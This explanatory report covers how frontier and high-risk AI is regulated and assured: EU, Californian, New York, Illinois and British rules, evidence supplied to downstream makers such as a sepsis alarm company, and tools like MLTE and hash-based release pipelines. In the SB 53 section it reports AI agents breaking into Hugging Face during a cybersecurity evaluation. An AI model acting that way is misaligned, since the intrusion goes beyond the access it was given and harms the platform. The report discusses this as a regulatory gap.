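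| US federal and California proposals | Automated driving system | Argument | Varies by proposal | Proposed in 2025 and 2026 |
| FDA review | Medical device for its intended use | Mostly listed items, often with a comparison to an earlier device | FDA | In force |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Health IT product, and its use in a hospital | Two arguments | The supplier and the hospital | In force |
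| Utah's acne pilot | Prescribing service for one condition | Neither; results of staged review | State officials and reviewing physicians | Running since October 2026 |
| EASA learning assurance | Aircraft system that contains a trained model | Listed objectives for the training process and the model | EASA | Guidance, with formal rules proposed |

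## Rules for general-purpose and frontier models

Rules for vehicles, medical devices and aircraft start from a stated use. The developer of a large language model can't state one, because customers may use the same model to draft letters, write software or summarise medical notes. The European Union and three American states have therefore placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, especially the most capable ones, known as frontier models. One practical reason for this is that only the developer has anything to show a regulator until somebody chooses a use.

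### Choosing which developers to cover

Legislators can't sort these models by use, so they sort them mainly by the computing power used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

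A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

This model would have the EU's heaviest duties but fall outside SB 53.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, without anyone first having to find that the model is dangerous. But computing power is a rough guide to ability, as the strong results of OpenAI's small o1-mini showed. Under the AI Act, a developer can therefore argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses rely on that model. California's law is less flexible. The final version of SB 53 removed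 the attorney general's power to make rules, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*, and instead has the Department of Technology send the legislature recommended changes.

SB 53 also uses a revenue threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This spares universities and small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A startup that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing could train one of the world's most capable models and would have to publish only a short report about it.

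### What Europe asks developers to justify

Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives much more. A developer that signs the code can use it to show compliance, while one that refuses, as Meta did, must show compliance in some other way.

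Signatories write a framework that describes their general approach, including how much risk they will accept. They also write a model report for each model and normally send it to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. The report must:

- describe the model and how the developer intends it to behave;
- justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
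- state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold;
- explain how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- document the risk assessment and include any reports from external evaluators.

This is close to a safety case, because the developer has to give reasons and evidence for its claim that the risks are acceptable. The duty to state when the justification would fail is especially useful. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited. A developer that relied on the same reason in a model report would have to say so and explain what increase in capability would change its conclusion.

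But the developer still chooses many of the standards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the code doesn't make clear how much justification is enough, and that many value judgements look like technical details. One of her examples is how to score a model that refuses a dangerous task in a test. Suppose a model gets 200 such tasks, completes 40, fails at 100 and refuses 60. If the developer counts refusals as successes, because the model may be able but unwilling to do the task, the model scores 50%. It scores 20% if the developer counts refusals as failures, and 29% if the developer leaves them out.

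When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it made the cautious choice to count refusals as successes, and it disclosed this. Another developer could choose differently, and two identical models would then appear to have very different abilities. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, and that each developer state what it chose and why. Regulators could then compare results based on the same choices, though this wouldn't establish which developer was right.

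### The Commission's new powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also request corrective measures and, if it finds a serious problem, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

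This could significantly increase how much outsiders can check. Seth and Sankarapu rated the Act's duties for these models as only partly checkable because they assumed the access that independent evaluators normally get through voluntary agreements. The Commission doesn't depend on such agreements, but it still needs people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and it will often be judging a model against criteria that the developer wrote. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers' laboratories.

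### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. ZwillGen lists what the new law left out, including annual third-party audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 itself became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

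The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from using models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

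A company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The framework is therefore binding, although the company decides much of what goes in it.

SB 53's definition of an incident has already caused difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't cover the attack. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this omission a mistake. Several of the law's categories of incident require someone to be hurt, so an attack that harms only computers can easily fall outside them, even if it is an early warning of something worse.

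New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

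| Regime | Duties apply from | Outside check | Does the developer have to argue that the risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | External evaluators in many cases; the Commission can run its own tests | Yes, in a report to the AI Office, if it has signed the code |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | None required | No; it publishes a framework and summaries of its assessments |
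| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No annual audit | No; it publishes a framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No; it publishes a framework |

Only the European code calls for something like an argued case, and the public may see no more than a summary of it. The American frameworks are easier for the public to read, but they mostly describe what a company will do, so a developer could follow its framework exactly without explaining why a particular model is safe enough to release.

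### How to verify what developers publish

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends the logic of SB 53. The report argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers learn what stricter rules would need to cover. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after his veto.

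The verifying is much less developed than the trusting. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that campaigns for stronger rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues largely accept that California has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also leave open how detailed the frameworks should be. (Some contributors have since joined Anthropic or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but aren't disinterested.)

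The work required for verification depends on what the verifier wants to establish. Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 40% on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons, and the developer reports a score of 31% for its new model. Anyone can confirm that the developer published a score. Checking whether it ran the test as its framework describes requires internal records and interviews. Checking whether 31% is correct requires access to the model, probably with some safeguards switched off, and enough time to try other ways of drawing out the knowledge.

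A verifier judging whether 40% is the right threshold would need the developer's reasons for thinking that a model below it couldn't give much help to someone building a weapon. SB 53 doesn't clearly require the developer to write those reasons down, so there may be nothing to verify. Illinois's audits will have the same problem if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its framework, because a company that follows a weak framework would pass.

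California may soon strengthen its rules. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the government, rather than companies, set baseline standards and that it require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that two recently signed laws create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. On 7 December legislators introduced AB 1. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the bill as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start.

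### Britain's proposals

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the world's leading public testers of frontier models, but no law requires developers to give it access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Three concern assurance directly: the state has no legal power to get access to models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release.

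The committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or any action if the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. For example, Anthropic didn't give the institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it, according to Martino Lena, although days later its chief executive committed the company to having embedded outside evaluators.

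The committee also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. This is a larger change than a right of access, because under SB 53 and the European code the developer sets most of its own thresholds, so even a verifier with complete access would be checking the model against the developer's idea of acceptable harm. In aviation, the regulator sets the target and manufacturers have to show that they meet it. Setting such targets for a general-purpose model would be hard, but a government could start with a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons.

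On 5 December the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), Blaise Metreweli, also called for independent researchers to get access before release. She contrasted annual worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion with the institute's £80 million, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That is £1 for every £25,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since much of the larger sum must go on data centres and chips, but it suggests that a right of access would need funding.

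The next day the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing. He argued on the BBC that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain it and could leave Britain without access to the best models. His remarks make it unlikely that the government's formal reply to the committee will support compulsory testing. The government prefers to seek international agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Meanwhile it relies on each sector's regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

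The worry about access has some basis, since developers have sometimes delayed new models in the EU and the UK, or not released them there at all, according to a June 2026 study by GovAI, a research organisation. But if Britain required the same evidence that developers already prepare for the EU, it would add fairly little to their costs. Relying on sector regulators also has a weakness, because a medical regulator can question the maker of a device but may have no power over the foreign company that trained the language model inside it.

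### Passing evidence to the maker of a high-risk system

Suppose the sepsis company adds a general-purpose language model to its alarm. It reads nurses' notes, which often mention confusion or shivering before any measurement changes, and passes the symptoms it finds to the company's own model. The company is responsible for the whole alarm under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but it didn't train the language model and can't inspect it.

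The sepsis company can test a lot by itself. It could run the model on 1,000 notes and count how often the model misses a symptom that two doctors found. But if those notes come from a public collection that the developer used in training, the results will look better than they should, and only the developer can say whether it used them. The company also has to know about other customers' problems and about changes to the model.

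The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on these models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum information developers must provide. Under the code of practice, signatories should usually answer reasonable requests for further information within 14 days.

| What the sepsis company needs | Does EU law make the developer supply it? |
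|---|---|
| Intended tasks, input formats and instructions for integration | Yes |
| Whether the test notes were in the training data | Only the type and origin of the data, where applicable |
| Results of tests on medical text, and known failures | Not listed, though the general duty may cover some of this |
| Warning before the developer changes or withdraws the model | Not listed |
| The developer's justification that the model's risks are acceptable | No; the model report goes to the AI Office |

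The last item matters less than the missing test results and warnings, because a justification about biological weapons won't help anyone judge a sepsis alarm. Without the results and warnings, the sepsis company would have to treat each unexplained change in the alarm's behaviour as a possible change in the language model.

The Act also requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, covering the information, access and help that the maker needs. This requirement is one of the high-risk rules, so it won't apply to a medical alarm until August 2028. Even then, the agreement will depend partly on bargaining power, and a small medical company has little to offer a frontier developer. Facchini found that developers' published terms don't guarantee a stable model or advance notice of changes.

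A further gap is that the Act exempts developers of genuinely open-source models from supplying this information, unless the model has systemic risk. The sepsis company could examine such a model's parameters and keep its copy unchanged for years, but it would have only a public summary of the training data. SB 53 gives downstream companies only what it makes developers publish, and it addresses catastrophic risk rather than uses involving medical notes.

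In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often in a worse position to find or prevent harm. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's proposals would put due diligence duties on developers as well.

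In a workable division of responsibility, the developer would answer for the facts that only it can know. It would give the sepsis company a short set of claims about one version of the model, the tests that support those claims, and the conditions under which the claims hold. It would also warn the company before anything changes. The sepsis company would test the model on nurses' notes, answer for the result, and report failures to the developer, who could tell other customers. The Act's rules allow this division but don't ensure it.

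### Industry's objections

The direct cost of complying with such rules is probably modest for large companies, although developers complain about the expense. If an annual audit cost $5 million, which is only a guess, it would take 1% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties. Delay is likely to cost more, because a competitor may release its model while the evaluators are still working. Complying with several sets of rules also costs more than complying with one. For example, a developer may have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, although it could meet the shorter deadline everywhere.

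A related objection is that AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, which is why AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory disclosure as a first step. This is a reasonable objection to fixing a particular test in law, but a weaker one to asking developers for a safety argument, since they can choose new tests each year and still explain why those tests are sufficient.

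Secrecy is a harder problem, because a full account of a model's safeguards could help attackers and details of its training could help competitors. SB 53 lets companies remove such material from what they publish, while the European code has them send the model report to a regulator in confidence. The European approach seems better for assurance, because a company may leave out of its public report the information a reviewer needs. METR, for example, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that were missing from the public report.

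The objections about open models are the strongest. A developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, and critics of SB 1047 called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to FPF. The usual reply is that this makes evidence before release more important. Metreweli said that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*), and the Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

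That reply works only for developers that a government can regulate. The committee observes that Chinese companies increasingly produce open models that are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A British company working on sepsis could download one of them regardless of what Parliament decided about testing. The company would have no supplier to question and would have to get its evidence by testing the copy it planned to use.

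## Consequences for development work

All of these rules leave the development team to produce the evidence. A team can train its model first and document it afterwards, or it can start with the claims it will have to support and plan the data, training and tests around them.

### The same alarm, built twice

Suppose the sepsis company runs its project both ways. In the first, data scientists gather whatever hospital records they can get, train several models and keep the one that scores best on held-out patients. A colleague then writes the model card and the technical file. The company learns of the hospital's laboratory delay during independent testing or, if the testers miss it, once the model is in use on the ward.

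In the second, the company and a hospital begin with the claims that the alarm will give a timely alert in at least 80% of cases and raise no more than 36 false alerts a day. For each claim, they ask what evidence would convince a sceptical reviewer. Evidence about timely alerts has to include when each laboratory result reached the record, so in the first month they ask for those times, and they learn about the delay before training anything.

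| | Train, then document | State the claims first |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever records are available | Records that can test the claims, with arrival times and enough patients over eighty |
| Training | Aims for the best overall score | Favours the stated claims, for example by penalising missed cases more heavily |
| Tests | Developers choose them after training | Independent testers write them, with pass marks, before training |
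| Nurses | Learn to use the finished alarm | Help to set the limit on false alerts |
| Release | A manager decides whether the results look good enough | The release waits until every required claim has support |
| Documents | Someone reconstructs them at the end | The team fills them in as it works |

The second workflow is close to the one that Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) propose in *Machine Learning with Requirements*. They expect requirements to change as a team learns what its data can support, so the team can go back from any stage to revise them. This is realistic, but it also lets a team whose model catches 76% of cases meet the requirement by lowering the limit to 75%. The company should have to record who changed a limit and why, and the hospital should have to agree to the change.

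Roles change too. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues note in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) that organisations often don't tell model developers what the surrounding system needs, and that the developers may work for a different team or company. The US Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) recommends involving testers early in development. But a tester who helped write the limits may be slow to notice that they are wrong. The company could have one tester help write the claims and another, who had no part in writing them, run the final tests.

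### Rejecting the model with the best score

A team that has stated its claims may have to reject its most accurate model. Kim (2026), in *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports*, gives an example from South Korea, where tenants often pay a landlord a large deposit and a public institution repays it if the landlord defaults. Kim used 246 test observations to compare models that predict next month's default rate for each housing type in each region.

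The model with the lowest average error was off by 2.7 percentage points, but it identified only 2 of the 25 worst cases. More than half of the observations were zero, so a model could keep its average error low by predicting low rates nearly everywhere. Kim chose a model trained with a heavier penalty for underestimates, which had an average error of 4.1 points but identified 14 of the 25. This model is clearly more useful to an office that has to decide which regions to investigate. With so few cases, though, its lead over a simple linear model that identified 11 could easily be luck.

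Accurate models can also break rules that everybody takes for granted. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe six models that label objects in driving videos, and 243 rules for those labels. One rule is that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. At least 89% of the predictions broke one or more rules. Some of the training labels broke them too, which a team could have discovered before training by writing down the rules.

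Giunchiglia and colleagues also trained models to predict a person's risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk within five years can't be lower than the risk within four, but two of the four types of model broke this rule at least once for over 99% of patients. The type with the fewest violations had the lowest score on the usual measure of accuracy. They admit that these errors would probably do little harm, but a doctor who saw one might still stop trusting the model.

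### MLTE

MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is an open-source process and software tool for agreeing on requirements and recording evidence against them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army developed it. As Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues described it in *MLTEing Models* (2023), it has five steps:

1. The developers and the model's future users agree on a performance goal and how to measure it.
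2. The developers train and test the model until it beats an agreed baseline.
3. Both sides meet again to agree on what the surrounding system needs, such as speed, low running costs or fairness.
4. The developers measure the model against each of these requirements, and the tool stores the results and compares them with the limits.
5. The tool compiles a report that everyone can read.

In this version, the system's needs came up only after the developers had a good model, so the process still partly put training first. The current guide, MLTE's *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation*, includes those needs in the first negotiation.

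To make a requirement testable, the team writes a short scenario that specifies the input, the conditions, what the model must do and how to measure it. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. The app must be right at least 90% of the time in every section of the garden, and it must run in 512 megabytes of memory because the garden lends out cheap devices. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could fail both requirements without knowing it.

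Another of their scenarios shows that a testable requirement can still be a poor one. The app must do as well on blurred photographs as on sharp ones, and it passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference. A team with only 20 photographs of each kind could see accuracy fall from 90% to 70% and still pass, because a test that small can't distinguish that fall from chance. A better requirement would set a maximum drop in accuracy and specify enough photographs to rule out a larger one.

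There is little evidence from MLTE's users. Maffey and colleagues had not evaluated it by 2023. A year later, Brower-Sinning and colleagues reported that several teams in one organisation had adopted it because many of their models were failing after delivery. Developers and product owners said it helped them identify more requirements and catch failures during testing rather than in production. The paper gives no counts and no comparison with teams that didn't use it. *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* (Lewis, 2024) also reports very positive feedback from the Army's AI centre, but the centre helped to develop the tool.

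Lewis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 22 practitioners about a list of 30 qualities, such as robustness and speed, that MLTE now uses. The survey did not ask about MLTE itself. When asked which properties they test or should test, participants mentioned accuracy about three times as often as speed or bias. More than half had little or no practical knowledge of such quality lists.

### A pipeline that can block a release

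Many teams already use an automated pipeline, software that prepares the data, trains the model, tests it and installs it. The sepsis company could extend its pipeline to keep the evidence attached to the right version of everything:

1. Whenever someone prepares data, trains a model or runs a test, the pipeline computes a hash of each file involved.
2. It stores each test result with the hashes of the model, the test records and the code that produced it.
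3. Each claim in the safety case points to the result it needs and the limit that result must meet.
4. Before a release, the pipeline computes the hashes again. It blocks the release if a result is missing, misses its limit or belongs to another version.

If the company retrains the model, the model's hash changes, the old result of 83% no longer counts, and the pipeline reopens the verification claim, as in the dynamic safety cases described earlier. Some proposed systems also combine all the hashes into one and publish it where the company can't alter it. An auditor could then detect a change to even a single patient's label, because the final hash would be different.

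A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that its contents are right. The alarm's first test used laboratory results that the ward would not yet have had, but every hash would have matched and the pipeline would have approved the release.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Zhao tries to automate the argument as well. Each piece of evidence becomes a record with six parts: the property, a description, the measure, the result, a link to the evidence with the model's or dataset's hash, and the conditions under which the result holds. Rules then calculate what follows when someone changes or combines components. Zhao calls the resulting network of records a "living" safety case.

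Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate, and the team adds 2,000 rated 80%. The pipeline records the weighted average accuracy of 92%. Some weeks after release, monitoring finds that the share of wrong answers has risen from 2% to 5%. Exceeding 3% triggers an alert to the engineers, and exceeding 4% makes the pipeline reinstall the previous version.

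The only evaluation is this walk-through with made-up numbers, which Zhao presents as a proof of concept. It included no outside users and no comparison with a team working by hand. Zhao expects a full check to take seconds, but bases this on how the number of steps grows with project size, not on timings.

The rules are the weakest part, because they contain the safety judgements. For two image classifiers that vote, Zhao suggests a "conservative" rule that gives the pair the lower of their two robustness scores. If one is right on 80% of manipulated images and the other on 60%, the rule gives the pair 60%. But the two may fail on different images, so both might be right on only 40%. If the pair answers only when both agree, its true score could be 40%, and an automated gate with a minimum of 50% would still let it through. In another example, a chatbot counts as truthful if its documents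 are accurate and it usually finds the right ones, but it can find the right document and still misreport it. An automated check of the rule would miss this gap, which Bloomfield and Rushby's demand for deductive steps would expose.

Zhao accepts that some judgements are hard to measure and proposes that the pipeline block a release unless experts have signed a review. For the sepsis alarm, someone should also have to sign each rule for combining evidence.

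### What teams do and what researchers propose

A recent review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), shows that ordinary practice is far from such systems. Nirujan and colleagues searched 2,590 records and found 44 studies of ways to apply principles such as fairness and accountability in working machine-learning systems.

Most of the studies propose a design, build a prototype or run a controlled experiment, and fewer report long-term use in real operations. The proposals include pipelines that block a release when evidence is missing, stricter gates for riskier models, and safety certificates that engineers renew as monitoring data arrive. Many papers call for human oversight, but few explain who should review which cases or what happens when reviewers disagree.

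Two of the 44 studies looked at what developers do in practice. One examined 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers mostly recorded conventional information such as training scores and settings, and rarely kept results for different groups of people or the privacy settings. So even teams that measure fairness may have no record to show an auditor. The other covered 53,925 open-source projects and found that tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for checking a model after release or detecting drift. Developers were more willing to adopt tools that helped them immediately than tools that required them to rebuild their pipelines.

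Open-source projects are an imperfect guide to medical or aviation companies, which have to keep more records and don't publish their pipelines. The choice of the 44 studies also involved a lot of judgement. The two screeners' agreement after reading the full papers was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion.

A few of the systems are more developed. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry monitors imaging AI at multiple healthcare facilities. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, the registry compares them with the imaging AI's output, and local staff can investigate disagreements. DocML, a documentation tool, prompts developers to describe a model while they write its code. This should help keep the documents up to date, because developers don't have to remember their reasons months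 later.

### Language models as authors and critics

Writing and updating a safety case takes a lot of time, so teams have a reason to give the work to a language model. Measurements of how well these models write or criticise whole safety cases are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from related tasks.

Kim tested eight language models on reports about the Korean housing forecasts, using 24 artificial cases. The models didn't make the forecasts. In one condition they received raw data, in another they also received a card listing the facts they were allowed to use, and in a third they received a fixed outline as well. Software then checked the reports:

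| What the language model received | Mentioned the most important period | Gave the correct figures for the trend | Used the high-risk comparison correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 21.9% | 70.8% | 77.1% |
| Raw data and fact card | 62.0% | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| Raw data, fact card and outline | 90.6% | 100% | 91.7% |

The card and outline made a large difference, but about one report in 12 still misused the high-risk comparison. Kim's models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But small error rates add up in a long document. If each of 40 statements had an independent 98% chance of being right, there would be a 45% chance that all 40 were right.

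Kim also showed a sample report to 51 analysts and other professionals. 88% rated it helpful, but only 63% agreed that they could detect errors or overstatements in its explanations. Fluent writing makes these harder to detect, since a reader may mistake a well-organised argument for a well-supported one. Nobody timed the participants, so the study doesn't show whether the reports saved any work.

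An Army officer's team won an internal contest with a tool for drafting evaluation plans. In *Solving The Wrong Problem* (Bader, 2026), the officer writes that the tool worked well and sped up early drafting but left the underlying workflow unchanged, and he doubts that drafting was the right problem to solve. A company that trains a model first and documents it later could have the same experience, because a drafting tool can't supply evidence the company never collected.

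A fact card also can't help with facts that are missing from it. A language model given the sepsis alarm's first test report could have described the 88% result perfectly and still missed the laboratory delay. It might be more useful as a critic. If asked how the test could be misleading, it might suggest twenty doubts, including late data, and a laboratory manager could dismiss the bad ones in an hour. Mistakes would do less harm here than in text the model writes for the safety case, where a false statement may go unnoticed.

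People may stop looking for doubts themselves when a language model does it for them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), an experiment with computer engineering students in Florence, reports that help from language models had a negative effect on their inspection of requirements. Experienced safety engineers may be less easily influenced, but the result is a reason to have people write down their own doubts before they see the model's. One study in the review by Nirujan and colleagues also found that a language model used as a judge could change its verdict when researchers only rearranged the material. A team that relies on a model as a critic should therefore run it several times, record its version and test it on safety cases with known flaws.

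### Delay now or rework later

Few published figures show how much money or time this work takes, especially at small companies. The Nimrod safety case cost over £400,000, and the outside review of DeepMind's argument took about four person-months, but neither figure is a good basis for estimating the work for a small medical product. If a safety case and its tests took nine person-months, they would use 9% of a year's work at a company of eight people and 0.4% at a company of 200. The small company would gain more from a shared template or a reusable set of tests, though each hospital would still have to supply its own evidence.

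Developers object that such duties slow improvements, and delay can harm patients as well as profits. At three cases of sepsis a day, an alarm that catches 76% of cases gives about 16 timely warnings a week, and one that catches 83% gives about 17.4. If the hospital has no alarm and waits four weeks for the better one, it loses about 64 warnings, which the better alarm would take about ten months to make up. On these figures, the wait would be hard to justify by the higher detection rate alone. But a hospital that skips the tests doesn't know that its alarm catches 76% of cases. Epic had reported good results for its first sepsis model, but the model missed 67% of cases at Michigan.

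The usual reply is that gathering evidence early prevents expensive rework. Giunchiglia and colleagues say it is well known that a fault costs more to repair the later a team considers the requirement behind it, but they cite textbooks on ordinary software rather than cost data from machine-learning projects. Lewis points out that failed tests cause compounding delays. Lewis also planned to measure the time between the end of development testing and success in operational tests, but gave no results. The best direct support is the experience of MLTE's users, which was favourable but not quantified.

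The data supporting the objection are no better. The study of 53,925 projects suggests that developers find the heavier tools burdensome, but it didn't measure whether those tools delayed improvements or prevented failures.

A company can still estimate when this work is worthwhile. If stating the claims and planning the evidence takes four extra weeks, and fixing a problem discovered after training takes 20 weeks of new data collection, retraining and testing, the planning saves time overall when it prevents such a problem in more than one project in five. A team that retrains the same model every year on similar records may fall below that rate, and could reuse most of its earlier plan. A team building its first alarm for an unfamiliar hospital probably won't fall below it, because it doesn't yet know how the laboratory keeps its records.
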